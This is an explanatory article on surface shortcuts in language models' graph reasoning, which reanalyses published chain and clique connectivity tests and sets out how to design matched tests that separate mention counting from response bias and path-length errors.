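# Surface Shortcuts in Language Models' Structured Reasoning: The Case of Graph Connectivity

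## Graph connectivity, mention counts and what a shortcut is

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Many questions people ask these models depend on a structure, such as a rail network or a chain of facts. The model can find the answer by working through the structure. It can also use a rule based on a surface feature of the wording that usually goes along with the right answer. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut. A single right answer is not enough to tell which method the model used.

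Graph connectivity is a convenient task for studying shortcuts. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and the task is to decide whether a path along the lines joins two given points. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) prove that training can favour a shortcut on this task. They chose it partly because an exact algorithm solves it, while much cruder rules give the same answers as the algorithm on typical random graphs.

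### Nodes, edges and paths

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, and lines that join them, called edges. Edges here have no direction, and no edge joins a node to itself. A path is a sequence of edges in which each begins where the previous one ended. Two nodes are connected if a path joins them, so connected nodes need not share an edge. A connected component is a set of nodes that are all connected to one another and to no node outside the set.

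The degree of a node is the number of edges that touch it. In a chain, a line of nodes each joined to the next, the two ends have degree 1 and every node between them has degree 2. In a clique, every node shares an edge with every other node, so each node in a clique of ten has degree 9.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?*, give a small example in the appendix to NLGraph, their collection of graph problems written out as text. It has seven nodes, numbered 0 to 6, and eight edges, which in numerical order are:

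(0,4) (1,2) (1,3) (1,6) (2,5) (2,6) (3,5) (5,6)

The question is whether a path joins node 4 and node 5.

Breadth-first search, a standard algorithm, can determine whether two nodes are connected. It starts at one of them and collects the nodes it can reach, going one edge further in each round. From node 4, the first round finds only one edge that touches 4, (0,4), and adds node 0. The second round finds only the same edge touching 0 and adds nothing. When a round adds nothing, the search has collected the whole component, here {0, 4}. Node 5 is not in it, so the answer is no. For nodes 3 and 6, the first round from 3 adds 1 and 5, and the second adds 2 and 6, so the answer is yes.

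The method is always correct because after r rounds the collection holds exactly the nodes at most r edges from the start. It also takes little computation, since the search looks at each edge at most twice, once from each end. The number of rounds needed grows with the distance between the two nodes, so neighbours need one round and the two ends of a 20-node chain need 19.

### Counting mentions

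An edge list also allows a much lazier approach. Each edge appears once, as a pair of node numbers, and so adds one mention to the node at either end. A node with three edges therefore appears three times. Mention frequency, meaning how often the text names a node, equals degree, and a reader can get every degree in the graph by counting numerals, without knowing what the brackets mean. (The question at the end names its two nodes once more, which raises both counts by one and makes no difference to the argument.)

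The identity between mention count and degree depends on the format. If the text instead lists each node followed by its neighbours, every node appears once as a heading and once in each neighbour's entry, so its count is its degree plus one. If the text repeats some edges or presents them within a story, the count may have no fixed relation to the degree.

For the seven-node graph the counts are as follows.

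| Node | Mentions in the edge list | Component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | {0, 4} |
| 4 | 1 | {0, 4} |
| 3 | 2 | {1, 2, 3, 5, 6} |
| 1, 2, 5, 6 | 3 each | {1, 2, 3, 5, 6} |

The rule "yes if both nodes appear at least twice, otherwise no" gives the right answer for 20 of the 21 pairs of the seven nodes, without following any edges. It answers yes for the ten pairs among nodes 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6, all of which are connected. It answers no for the other eleven, which is correct for the ten pairs with one node in the small component and one in the large component. The only error is the pair 0 and 4, which an edge joins directly although each node appears just once. Answering yes every time would get 11 pairs right.

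This example makes the rule look better than it is. The threshold of two suits this graph, and a graph with one dense cluster and one separate pair of nodes is close to the best case for mention counting.

### Why the count works on random graphs

Researchers mostly generate their test graphs at random. An Erdős–Rényi graph has a fixed number of nodes, and each pair is independently joined by an edge with the same probability. Ye and colleagues train small models on such graphs with 20 nodes and an edge probability of 0.08.

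Each node then has 19 possible edges and an average of 1.52 actual edges. The chance that it has none is 0.92¹⁹, or about 0.21, so a typical graph contains around four isolated nodes. An isolated node never appears in the edge list, so its mention count is zero. About 36% of all pairs include at least one isolated node, and for these pairs the zero count always correctly indicates that the two nodes are not connected.

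Most of the well-connected nodes share one large component, which the literature on random graphs calls the giant component. Bonneau, Biham and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical analysis of edges and bredges in configuration model networks*, explain why high-degree nodes tend to be in it: a node belongs to the giant component if at least one of its neighbours does, so every extra edge is another chance to get in. The formula, which Tishby, Biham and colleagues (2018), in *Revealing the Micro-Structure of the Giant Component in Random Graph Ensembles*, also use, follows from the same thought. Let g be the share of all nodes that lie in the giant component. A node of degree k stays outside only if all k of its neighbours do. Each does so with probability 1 − g, and in a large sparse random graph the neighbours are close to independent, because short loops are rare. The node's chance of being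 inside is therefore

1 − (1 − g)ᵏ

With a mean degree of 1.52, solving g = 1 − exp(−1.52g) gives g ≈ 0.60. A node that appears once in the edge list therefore has a 60% chance of being in the giant component. The chance is 84% for a node with two mentions and 93% for one with three. Any two nodes in the giant component are connected, so a pair with one mention each is connected about 35% of the time, and a pair with three mentions each about 87% of the time. By the formulas of Tishby and colleagues, nodes in the giant component have about 2.1 edges each on average, and all other nodes about 0.6. These results are for very large graphs and are only roughly right for 20 nodes, where two nodes are also fairly often connected within a small component.

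By the same formula, the "at least twice" rule is right on roughly 76% of pairs in a large graph of this density, compared with 65% for always answering no. This is well below 20 out of 21. But Wang and colleagues, for example, balance their connectivity questions so that half the pairs are connected. On a balanced set drawn from these sparse graphs, a model can do better with an even cruder rule, answering yes unless one of the two nodes is missing from the list. This rule is right on every connected pair and on the roughly 60% of unconnected pairs that contain an isolated node. Its overall accuracy is about 80%, which could easily be mistaken for a moderate ability to reason about graphs.

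How well mention counts predict connectivity depends on the graph's density. If the mean degree is below 1, no giant component forms, and two frequently mentioned nodes may well be in different small components. If the mean degree is very high, nearly all pairs of nodes are connected, so mention counts help little in predicting which pairs are.

### What makes a rule a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the general definition of a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding test conditions. One of its examples is an image classifier that recognises cows on grass but fails on a cow at the beach because it relied on the grass.

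They also trained a small network to tell stars from moons, as a toy case in which the cause is easy to see. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to chance when they broke the link between position and shape, because it had learned the positions. The original images can be classified by at least three rules, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and testing on similar images cannot show which rule a network has learned.

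The same paper classifies decision rules by which problems they work on, and its scheme can also be applied to connectivity. The rule "Yes if the first node has an even number" fails even on the training problems. A memorised table of training graphs and their answers works on those graphs but fails on new ones from the same generator, which is overfitting. Mention counting still does well on the new graphs, but it fails on some out-of-distribution problems, which come from a different source than the training problems. Following the edges works on all the out-of-distribution problems too.

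The definition of a path fixes the intended rule for graph connectivity. This is an advantage over classifying pictures of cows, since Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder". Outsiders rarely know what a commercial language model was trained on, so the definition of a shortcut has to refer to "the usual problems" instead of "the training problems". A shortcut is then a rule that uses a surface cue to give right answers on the usual problems and fails when the cue and the graph's structure disagree.

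The cue works because of a spurious correlation, a statistical link between cue and answer that holds in a set of problems but does not follow from the task. Part of the link between mentions and connectivity does follow from the task. A node with no edges is connected to no other node. Two nodes in a graph of n nodes must be connected if their degrees add up to n − 1 or more, because there are only n − 2 other nodes, so the two must either be neighbours or share a neighbour. Between these extremes, the counts do not determine the answer, and the correlation comes from the generator.

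Graphs that break the rule are easy to build. The two ends of a long chain are connected but have only one mention each. Two nodes in separate cliques of ten have nine mentions each but are not connected (their degrees add up to 18, one short of the 19 that would guarantee a connection in a graph of 20 nodes). Nodes 0 and 4, the pair that the rule missed in the seven-node graph, also form a chain, though a very short one.

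### Slips and guesses

A wrong answer need not come from a shortcut. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, the question about nodes 4 and 5. It answered yes and gave the path 4, 0, 6, 2, 5, but the list contains no edge between 0 and 6. Mention counting can't explain this error, because node 4 appears only once in the list and the mention rule therefore gives the correct answer, no.

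The natural reading is that the model used the right method, following edges, but mistakenly included one that does not exist. It may instead have been inclined to answer yes from the start and produced a path to match. One reply is not enough to rule out such a response bias, which is a tendency to give the same answer whatever the question.

GPT-4, the stronger model in the comparison, answered no and correctly described the two components. The "no" alone would not show whether GPT-4 used the edges, since the mention rule gives the same answer. The description is some evidence that it did, though a written explanation does not have to match the process that produced the answer. For such cases, Geirhos and colleagues recommend a cautious default adapted from animal psychology, which is not to credit a system with a high-level ability if a shortcut adequately explains the result. This default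 is sensible for right answers, but it does not justify attributing every wrong answer to a shortcut.

Over many questions, the causes produce different error patterns. Random guessing gets about 50% of a balanced set of yes/no questions right, whatever the graphs look like. Slips become more likely as the number of steps grows, regardless of mention counts. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes ten steps without an error about 60% of the time. A model that relied entirely on the "at least twice" rule would get every question about the ends of a chain wrong, but it would answer correctly whenever mention counts and graph structure agreed.

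Unlike a slip, a shortcut fails predictably, on a class of problems that one can recognise in advance. An average score can hide these failures. If one problem in twenty belongs to this class, a model can fail all of them and still score 95%. Asking the same question several times and taking the majority answer helps against slips if they are independent, but not against a shortcut based on mention counts, because the counts are the same every time.

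### Graphs that nobody writes down

Connectivity matters for language models mainly in tasks where the graph is hidden, because a few lines of ordinary code can search an explicit edge list without error. A multi-hop question, for example, requires several facts in sequence. To find the country where a novel's author was born, one goes from the novel to the author, then to a town, then to a country. The people, places and works are nodes, and the facts are edges. In planning, situations are nodes and actions are edges, usually one-way, and a plan exists if a path leads from the present situation to the goal. Wang and colleagues add another such task, tracking what different characters in a story believe.

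In such tasks, a model might similarly rely on mention counts and judge two people to be related because their names keep coming up in a passage, even if the passage doesn't relate them. Results on edge lists do not establish that models make this mistake, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that not all of their graph tasks clearly correspond to an application. However, edge lists let the experimenter vary the counts and the structure separately, and a generated graph has a certain answer and is very unlikely to have appeared in the training text.

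## The chain and clique tests of 2023

Mention counting fails on the two ends of a chain and on two nodes in separate cliques. In 2023 Wang and colleagues tested a language model on a set of questions about each case. Under most prompts, its accuracy fell steeply on the chains but fell less or not at all on the cliques. They concluded that language models rely on spurious correlations, such as mention frequency, when answering questions about graphs.

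The results show that the model's good scores on ordinary questions did not carry over to chains. They are much weaker evidence that it was counting mentions, because chain questions also differ from ordinary ones in other ways.

### The ordinary questions

NLGraph contains eight kinds of graph problem. The standard version, which Wang and colleagues used for their tests, has 5,902 problems, and an extended version has 29,370. Connectivity accounts for 2,232 of the standard problems: 352 easy ones on graphs of 5 to 10 nodes, 1,200 medium ones on 11 to 25 nodes and 680 hard ones on 26 to 35 nodes. Wang and colleagues made each question by generating a graph, picking two nodes at random and asking whether a path joins them. They then discarded surplus questions so that half the answers were yes.

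The edge probabilities were 0.3, 0.7 and, except in the hard set, 1.0, far above the 0.08 that Ye and colleagues used. Except at the smallest sizes, unedited random graphs this dense contain almost no unconnected pairs. In a 20-node graph with an edge probability of 0.3, a given node has no edges in about one of every 900 graphs, and at 1.0 every pair shares an edge. Wang and colleagues say they edited graphs to suit each task but don't describe the edits for connectivity.

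The printed examples suggest that the test graphs were built from separate dense blocks. In the seven-node graph from the previous section, the larger component has 7 of its 10 possible edges. In a 14-node example, nodes 4 and 12 connect only to each other, and the other 12 nodes have 45 of their 66 possible edges. Both densities are about 0.7.

A later count points the same way. Dai, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Graph Reasoning Ability of Large Language Models*, sorted NLGraph's connectivity questions by type. Added up over the three difficulty levels, their figures are:

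| Pair in the question | Number of questions | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| One edge apart | 717 | yes |
| Two edges apart | 334 | yes |
| Three to five edges apart | 65 | yes |
| In separate components, both mentioned | 917 | no |
| At least one node never mentioned | 199 | no |

In 82% of the unconnected pairs, both nodes appear in the edge list. The rule "yes unless one of the two nodes is missing from the list" scores about 80% on a balanced set of sparse random graphs but only 59% here. Many of the graphs are also quite dense. The medium-sized graphs behind the separate-component questions average 19 nodes and 71 edges, so the average node has about 7.5 edges. Some of these pairs probably resemble the clique case, although an average over whole graphs does not give the degrees of the two nodes in the question.

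### One model, five prompts

The model behind the main results was text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model in the GPT-3 line. Wang and colleagues compared five ways of prompting it:

- Zero-shot prompting gives the model only the graph and the question.
- Few-shot prompting puts four solved examples before the question.
- Chain-of-thought prompting also uses four examples, but their solutions include the intermediate steps. (The name has nothing to do with chains in a graph.)
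- Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting asks for step-by-step reasoning without giving any examples.
- Self-consistency samples five chain-of-thought answers and takes the majority.

Solved examples raised scores considerably on the ordinary questions. Few-shot prompting scored 93.75% on the easy set, 83.83% on the medium set and 76.61% on the hard set. Chain-of-thought prompting did about as well, and self-consistency did slightly better, averaging 86.82% over the three sets. Without solved examples, zero-shot prompting scored 83.81% on the easy set and 63.38% on the hard set, and zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting averaged 71.30%.

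Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, but only on 19 sample problems across the eight tasks. They tested code-davinci-002 on other tasks. All the published chain and clique scores therefore come from a single model.

### Building the chains and cliques

For the chain set, Wang and colleagues generated graphs in which every component is a chain and asked whether the two ends of one chain are connected, so the right answer is always yes. For the clique set, they generated graphs made of several dense subgraphs and asked whether two nodes in different subgraphs are connected, so the right answer is always no. Each subgraph has an edge probability of 0.7 or 1.0, and those at 0.7 are not strictly cliques. Each set has 120 questions.

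The paper describes the two cases as the exact opposite of the spurious correlation, which is true of mention counts. It does not report the number of chains per graph, the sizes of the dense subgraphs or the lengths of the chains, and chain length matters for interpreting the results.

These are their scores, in per cent, with the printed difference from the general questions in brackets:

| Prompting method | General questions | Chains | Cliques |
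|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 74.67 | 51.67 (-23.00) | 60.83 (-13.84) |
| Few-shot | 83.33 | 45.00 (-35.33) | 73.33 (-10.00) |
| Chain-of-thought | 85.33 | 40.83 (-44.50) | 85.00 (-0.33) |
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | 66.00 | 92.50 (+26.50) | 52.50 (-13.50) |
| Self-consistency | 82.67 | 44.17 (-38.50) | 83.33 (+0.66) |
| Average | 78.40 | 54.83 (-23.57) | 71.00 (-7.40) |

The few-shot difference on chains is a misprint. Going from 83.33 to 45.00 is a drop of 38.33 points.

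It is also unclear which questions the general column covers. Its scores don't match those for any difficulty level in the main results, or their average. All five are consistent with a sample of 150 questions, which would give a sampling error of 6 to 8 points either way. The chain and clique scores, based on 120 questions each, have an error of up to about 9 points. The 10-point clique drop under few-shot prompting is therefore about as large as chance could produce, while the four large drops on chains are well beyond that.

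### A drop "of more than 40%"

Wang and colleagues summarise the table as a drop "of more than 40% across various settings". Only one of the ten chain and clique scores, chain-of-thought prompting on chains, fell by more than 40 percentage points, from 85.33 to 40.83. Three scores, all on chains, fell by more than 40% of their starting value. The drops were 46% for few-shot prompting, 52% for chain-of-thought prompting and 47% for self-consistency.

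No clique score fell nearly as much on either measure. The largest relative loss on cliques was about 20%, and the scores hardly changed with chain-of-thought prompting or self-consistency. Averaged over all five methods, accuracy fell by 23.57 points on chains and 7.40 points on cliques.

The headline result also omits the one chain score that rose. With zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting, the model scored 66.00% on the general questions and 92.50% on chains. This increase is hard to explain if the model judges connectivity by how often nodes are mentioned, because both nodes in the chain questions are mentioned only once.

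### Yes on chains, no on cliques

The correct answer is yes for every chain and no for every clique, so the model's accuracy is the rate at which it answered yes on chains and no on cliques. A bias toward one answer therefore raises one score and lowers the other. A model that ignored the graph and answered yes 90% of the time would score about 90% on chains and 10% on cliques, for a mean of 50%.

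Mention counting lowers both scores, except in its crudest form. The "at least twice" rule would score zero on chains and close to zero on cliques. The crudest rule is "yes unless a node is missing". No node is missing from these questions, so this rule answers yes to all 240 and cannot be distinguished from a bias towards yes.

The mean of the two scores is therefore about 50% under pure response bias and near zero under pure counting with a threshold of two. The figures below are calculated from the published scores; Wang and colleagues do not report them.

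| Prompting method | Yes on chains | Yes on cliques | Mean accuracy on the two cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 51.7% | 39.2% | 56.3% |
| Few-shot | 45.0% | 26.7% | 59.2% |
| Chain-of-thought | 40.8% | 15.0% | 62.9% |
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | 92.5% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Self-consistency | 44.2% | 16.7% | 63.8% |

With every method, the model answered that two nodes were connected more often when they were the ends of a chain than when they were in separate cliques. A model that relied mainly on counting mentions would do the reverse, since the clique nodes are mentioned far more often. Counting may still have influenced some answers, but it can't have been the main factor.

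The strongest evidence for counting comes from zero-shot prompting, where scores fell by 23.00 points on chains and 13.84 on cliques, as Wang and colleagues' hypothesis predicts. However, the chain score of 51.67% is close to the 50% expected from random guessing, and the clique score of 60.83% is not far above it. A model that understood little about these graphs and mostly guessed would get similar scores.

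The results for zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting are consistent with a bias towards answering yes. The chain score rose and the clique score fell. Their mean, 72.5%, is 6.5 points above the score on the general questions, a difference within sampling error, so the two special cases taken together were no harder for the model under this prompt than the general questions.

The three methods that use solved examples tend to answer no, but this tendency doesn't fully explain their results. By itself, it would have raised their clique scores well above their general scores, balancing the losses on chains, and this did not happen. With chain-of-thought prompting, the clique score stayed at 85% while the chain score halved, so something made the chains harder.

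Roy and Saifuddin (2026), in *Surface Cues Over Structure*, found a similar bias towards one answer in a medical setting. They gave six language models graphs of brain activity, in which an edge means that the activity of two regions is strongly correlated, and asked whether the person had ADHD. The predictions depended more on each model's built-in preference for one diagnosis and on the prompt's wording and format than on the graph. Of the 768 subjects, 488 did not have ADHD, so a model that never diagnosed it would be right 64% of the time. For this reason, they report results separately for each class. However, the task has no exact algorithm to serve as the intended rule, and it is uncertain how accurately even a perfect reader could diagnose ADHD from the graph.

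### Long paths

The ends of a chain can be much further apart than the pairs in ordinary questions. In NLGraph's general set, 94% of the connected pairs are one or two edges apart, and none are more than five apart. A model that tries to follow the edges of a long chain may lose track of them or stop early, and then report that there is no path. On cliques the same failure does no harm, because "no path" is the right answer. This would produce the low scores on chains and undamaged scores on cliques seen with chain-of-thought prompting.

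The solved examples may have made this worse. Wang and colleagues took them from the extended version of NLGraph. If its paths are as short as those in the standard version, almost every example showed either a path of one or two edges or no path. The prompt that did well on chains had no examples, so it could not have taught the model that paths are short. This explanation is a guess, but it accounts for the difference between the prompts, which mention counting does not explain.

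A model could also get good scores on the general set while hardly searching at all. Based on the counts by Dai and colleagues, and assuming that the chains have more than two edges, some simple rules would score as follows:

| Rule | General set | Chains | Cliques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes unless a node is missing from the list | 59% | 100% | 0% |
| Yes only if the list contains an edge between the two nodes | 82% | 0% | 100% |
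| Yes only if the two nodes are at most two edges apart | 97% | 0% | 100% |

The middle rule only requires finding one pair of numbers in the list. It would score 89% on the easy questions, 85% on the medium ones and 74% on the hard ones, within about five points of what text-davinci-003 scored with few-shot prompting. The match may be a coincidence. The model was right on more than 40% of the chains, so it cannot have followed this rule throughout, and the sample replies that Wang and colleagues print from GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 trace two-edge paths. But the rule is clearly a shortcut, and it predicts the failure on chains without counting mentions, so the chain results do not identify which shortcut the model used, if it used one.

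The majority vote also suggests that some chain questions were much easier than others. If the model had the same 41% chance of success on every chain question, taking the majority of five independent answers would lower its score to about 33%, because each answer would be more likely to be wrong than right. It actually scored 44%. Differences in length would explain this, but mention counts would not, since the two ends are mentioned once each in every question. The comparison with the single-answer score is loose because the five answers were sampled at a higher temperature (a setting that adds randomness).

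In their appendix, Wang and colleagues report that length also affects accuracy on a related task, finding the shortest path between two nodes. The accuracy of text-davinci-003 fell steadily as the number of nodes on that path increased. Wang and colleagues describe this as brittleness to the scale of the problem and don't connect it to the chain results.

### A test that varied path length

Dai and colleagues built a connectivity dataset with equal numbers of node pairs at each distance from one to five edges, and as many unconnected pairs as connected ones. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 3 (an open model from Meta), and asked for the path as well as the answer. The results below are for the largest undirected graphs, about 30 nodes each, written as edge lists. The figures in brackets count only answers that came with a valid path.

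| Pair in the question | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two edges apart | 100% (92%) | 100% (86%) | 100% (92%) |
| Three or four edges apart | 65% (47%) | 93% (69%) | 92% (59%) |
| Five edges apart | 74% (38%) | 90% (58%) | 94% (42%) |
| One node without edges | 100% | 92% | 84% |
| In separate components | 18% | 34% | 20% |

The share of valid paths falls with distance for all three models, which supports the path-length explanation. But longer paths also tend to occur in sparser graphs. In this set, the graphs used for one-edge questions average about 15 edges per node, while those used for five-edge questions average about 6. The more distant nodes were therefore probably mentioned less often, so mention counting could also explain the trend. Separating the two explanations requires graphs in which distance changes while mention counts stay the same.

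The bottom row is harder to explain by counting. GPT-3.5-turbo answered yes to 82% of the pairs in separate components but only 65% of the pairs three or four edges apart, although the graphs containing the connected pairs were denser on average. The row does fit a strong bias towards yes. On these larger graphs, a yes from GPT-3.5-turbo was no evidence that two nodes more than two edges apart were connected.

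This is the opposite of text-davinci-003's tendency to answer "no" when given solved examples. Dai and colleagues found that adding solved examples to GPT-4's prompt made it better at recognising separate components, which they attribute to the examples teaching it to answer "no connection" when it found no path. The same effect could explain text-davinci-003's tendency. If so, the examples would have protected its clique scores and lowered its scores on any chain it failed to follow to the end.

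All three models nearly always recognised that a node missing from the edge list had no connections, whatever the size of the graph. Dai and colleagues suspect that the models use a shortcut, treating any unmentioned node as isolated, but this inference is always correct when the edge list is complete.

### Two prompts meant to help

Wang and colleagues also proposed two additions to the prompt. Build-a-graph prompting adds a sentence after the description of the graph that tells the model to construct the graph from its nodes and edges before answering. Algorithmic prompting places a description of a suitable algorithm, such as depth-first search, before the solved examples. They combined each with chain-of-thought prompting and tested it on three tasks: deciding whether a graph contains a cycle, finding the shortest path, and finding a Hamilton path (a path that visits every node exactly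 once). The average scores were:

| Task | Chain-of-thought | With build-a-graph | With algorithmic prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 66.75 | 72.44 | 71.78 |
| Shortest path | 51.51 | 55.76 | 51.66 |
| Hamilton path | 24.00 | 22.34 | 22.09 |

The reported gains of 3.07% to 16.85% on the two easier tasks are relative gains on selected scores. The upper figure is the rise from 63.33 to 74.00 on medium cycle questions with algorithmic prompting. The range leaves out the scores that fell, such as the one for easy cycle questions, which went from 84.67 to 77.33 with the same prompt.

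It is also doubtful that the gains came from building a graph. On the shortest-path task, replacing the build-a-graph sentence with general advice to think step by step lowered scores by only a point or two, from 67.78 to 66.22 on easy questions and from 33.50 to 32.50 on hard ones. Scores rose when a row of dots of the same length replaced the description of the algorithm, from 63.89 to 66.67 on easy questions and from 28.00 to 31.00 on hard ones.

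There are no published results for either prompt on connectivity, although one table caption names the task. Wang and colleagues also do not report trying either prompt on the chains or cliques. Doing so would have been useful, because a prompt that got the model to use the edges should have raised the scores wherever a surface rule was causing the errors.

### How later work uses the result

Other papers have cited the chain and clique results as evidence of a shortcut. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) argues from the high failure rate on these graphs that the model has not learned the search algorithm, or does not apply it consistently, and is therefore using a shortcut. The conclusion that it uses a shortcut does not follow, because a model can apply the right algorithm inconsistently when it makes mistakes on long paths, and it can fail on one kind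 of graph because it is biased towards one answer.

Rerunning the tests on newer models and reporting scores by chain length would settle some of this, but no one appears to have published such a rerun. Tests of reasoning models have reused NLGraph's ordinary hard questions, where the connected pairs of nodes are nearly always close together.

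## How to design a test that isolates a shortcut

The chain questions of 2023 differed from ordinary questions in several ways at once, so the low scores on them had several possible causes. A test can link errors to one shortcut only if it changes the suspected cue and keeps everything else the same.

The method has five steps:

1. Name the cue precisely enough to compute it, for example "the number of times each of the two nodes appears in the edge list".
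2. Write down what a model that used the cue would answer, including the questions it would get right.
3. Build questions on which the cue and the structure point to different answers.
4. Hold everything else fixed, such as path length, graph size and the order of the edges.
5. Compare the errors with the prediction, and with what other causes would produce, such as response bias or losing track of long paths.

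Step 2 is easy to skip. But almost any drop in accuracy can look like a shortcut afterwards, so the prediction should come first.

### Origins in language inference

Researchers developed much of this method on natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models answered yes whenever all the words of the second sentence also appeared in the first. That rule gives the right answer when the first sentence is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the second is "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer when the first is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge". In MNLI, a standard training set for the task, 2,158 sentence pairs supported the rule and only 261 contradicted it.

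Their test, HANS, covers this word-overlap rule and two narrower versions, one for when the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first and one for when it is a complete grammatical unit of the first. For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 examples from each template, 30,000 in total. They chose nouns and verbs that fit together in any combination, because a model could otherwise reject an absurd second sentence, such as one about a book reading a student, without using the first. They also used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions, so unfamiliar grammar could not explain a failure.

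BERT, a leading model at the time, scored 84% on ordinary MNLI questions. These are its scores on HANS:

| Suspected rule | Rule gives the right answer | Rule gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Unbroken stretch | 99% | 4% |
| Grammatical unit | 98% | 16% |

A guesser would get about half of each group right. The six separate scores don't fit that pattern, even though their average, 55%, looks like guessing.

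The sentences were also harder for people. Crowd workers averaged 76%, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study, but they did about equally well whether the right answer was yes (75%) or no (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 similar examples to the training data, BERT's accuracy rose to 100% in all six groups, so it was capable of the task. But when they left some templates out of the extra data, BERT got 0% on one of the omitted templates, passive sentences where the right answer was yes. The extra data still contained passives where the answer was no, and BERT may have learned to answer no to all passives.

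In HANS, the second sentence always consists of words from the first, so the cue is always present. A model that answered yes to every question would therefore get much the same results as one that relied on the cue. BERT's MNLI score makes it unlikely that BERT does this, but that evidence comes from outside the test. A connectivity test can check for it directly by including questions without the cue.

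Another approach is to edit existing test questions to make contrast sets. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small changes to questions from ten datasets. The changes usually altered the right answer but kept most of the wording, along with any cues in it. For example, one edit changed "dogs" to "cats" in a question about a photo of two dogs. Gardner and colleagues then measured contrast consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets the original and every edited version right.

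On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, with a consistency of 77.8%. On DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, another model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2, with a consistency of 39.0%. Consistency was lower still, at 17.3%, on a grammar task that involved deciding whether a phrase such as "with forks" or "with meatballs" belongs to "ate" or to "spaghetti". Since each question had only two sensible answers, the model must have nearly always made the same choice whatever the phrase was. Gardner and colleagues point out that such a test can show that a model has the wrong rule, but not that it has the right one.

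*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls tests of this kind sensitivity tests, because they make the smallest change that should alter the answer. Invariance tests instead make a change that should not affect the answer, such as renumbering a graph's nodes when testing connectivity.

### Two graphs with the same mention counts

A sensitivity test for mention counting needs two graphs in which every node has the same degree but the answer differs. The smallest example, constructed here for illustration, has six nodes and six edges:

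- Two triangles: (1,2) (2,3) (1,3) (4,5) (5,6) (4,6)
- One ring: (1,2) (2,3) (1,4) (4,5) (5,6) (3,6)

Replacing (1,3) and (4,6) with (1,4) and (3,6) turns the two triangles into a ring. Nodes 1, 3, 4 and 6 each lose one edge and gain one, so every node still appears twice. Nodes 2 and 5 are in separate triangles before the swap, but the path 2, 1, 4, 5 joins them in the ring, so the correct answer changes from no to yes.

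A rule that uses only mention counts has the same input in both cases, so it must give the same answer to both questions and gets exactly one right. This holds for any threshold or formula. Chains and cliques are weaker tests because they only catch rules that treat few mentions as a no or many mentions as a yes.

The swap also removes the triangles, merges two components into one, and adds edges that join low-numbered nodes to high-numbered ones. Randomly renumbering the nodes removes the numbering difference, but removing the others requires a larger graph.

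*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin et al., 2026) uses the same idea to test whether models know when to act on a request, ask a question or propose a change to the constraints. Some tasks involve a graph of which person may receive which object. In each matched pair of graphs, every person and object has the same number of permissions in both versions, but only one version allows a complete assignment. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model, made no wrong decisions on the constraint pairs, which include these graphs, so it can't have relied on counting permissions.

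### The two-by-two design

A degree-preserving pair shows whether a model uses anything beyond the mention counts. A test also has to vary the counts to measure how much they influence the model's answers. This requires four kinds of question, one for each combination of many or few mentions and connected or unconnected nodes.

The following graphs, again constructed for illustration, supply all four. The connected version has two chains of six nodes, a1 to a6 and b1 to b6, and the question is whether a1 and a6, which are five edges apart, are connected. The unconnected version replaces the middle edges (a3,a4) and (b3,b4) with (a3,b4) and (b3,a4). This swaps the second halves of the chains, so a1 and a6 are in different components.

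Then add eight nodes with one edge each. For the many-mentions version, attach two of them to each of the four chain ends, so that a1 and a6 have three mentions each. For the few-mentions version, attach two to each of the nodes next to the ends (a2, a5, b2 and b5), so that a1 and a6 have one mention each.

All four graphs have 20 nodes, 18 edges and two components of ten nodes. The path is five edges long in both connected graphs. An unconnected pair has no path length to match, but a search from a1 covers ten nodes in every version before it runs out. (GraphNIAH, a test of reasoning models described later, also uses matched components.)

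The text should also match. The tester should number the nodes at random, shuffle the edges, and put each replacement edge on the line of the edge it replaces. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) describes similar precautions for logic problems: new random names in every problem, a shuffled order, and a randomly chosen axiom to corrupt when making a statement unprovable.

Different ways of answering then predict different patterns:

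| How the model answers | Many mentions, connected | Many mentions, not connected | Few mentions, connected | Few mentions, not connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows all the edges | yes | no | yes | no |
| Yes if both nodes appear at least twice | yes | yes | no | no |
| Always yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Yes only if the nodes are at most two edges apart | no | no | no | no |

The last three all score 50% overall, but they differ in the share of yes answers in each column. Suppose a model answers yes to 90%, 40%, 70% and 10% of the questions, in the order of the table. Being connected raises the average yes rate from 25% to 80%, an effect of 55 points. Having many mentions raises it from 40% to 65%, an effect of 25 points. This model mostly uses the structure, but the mention counts also affect its answers.

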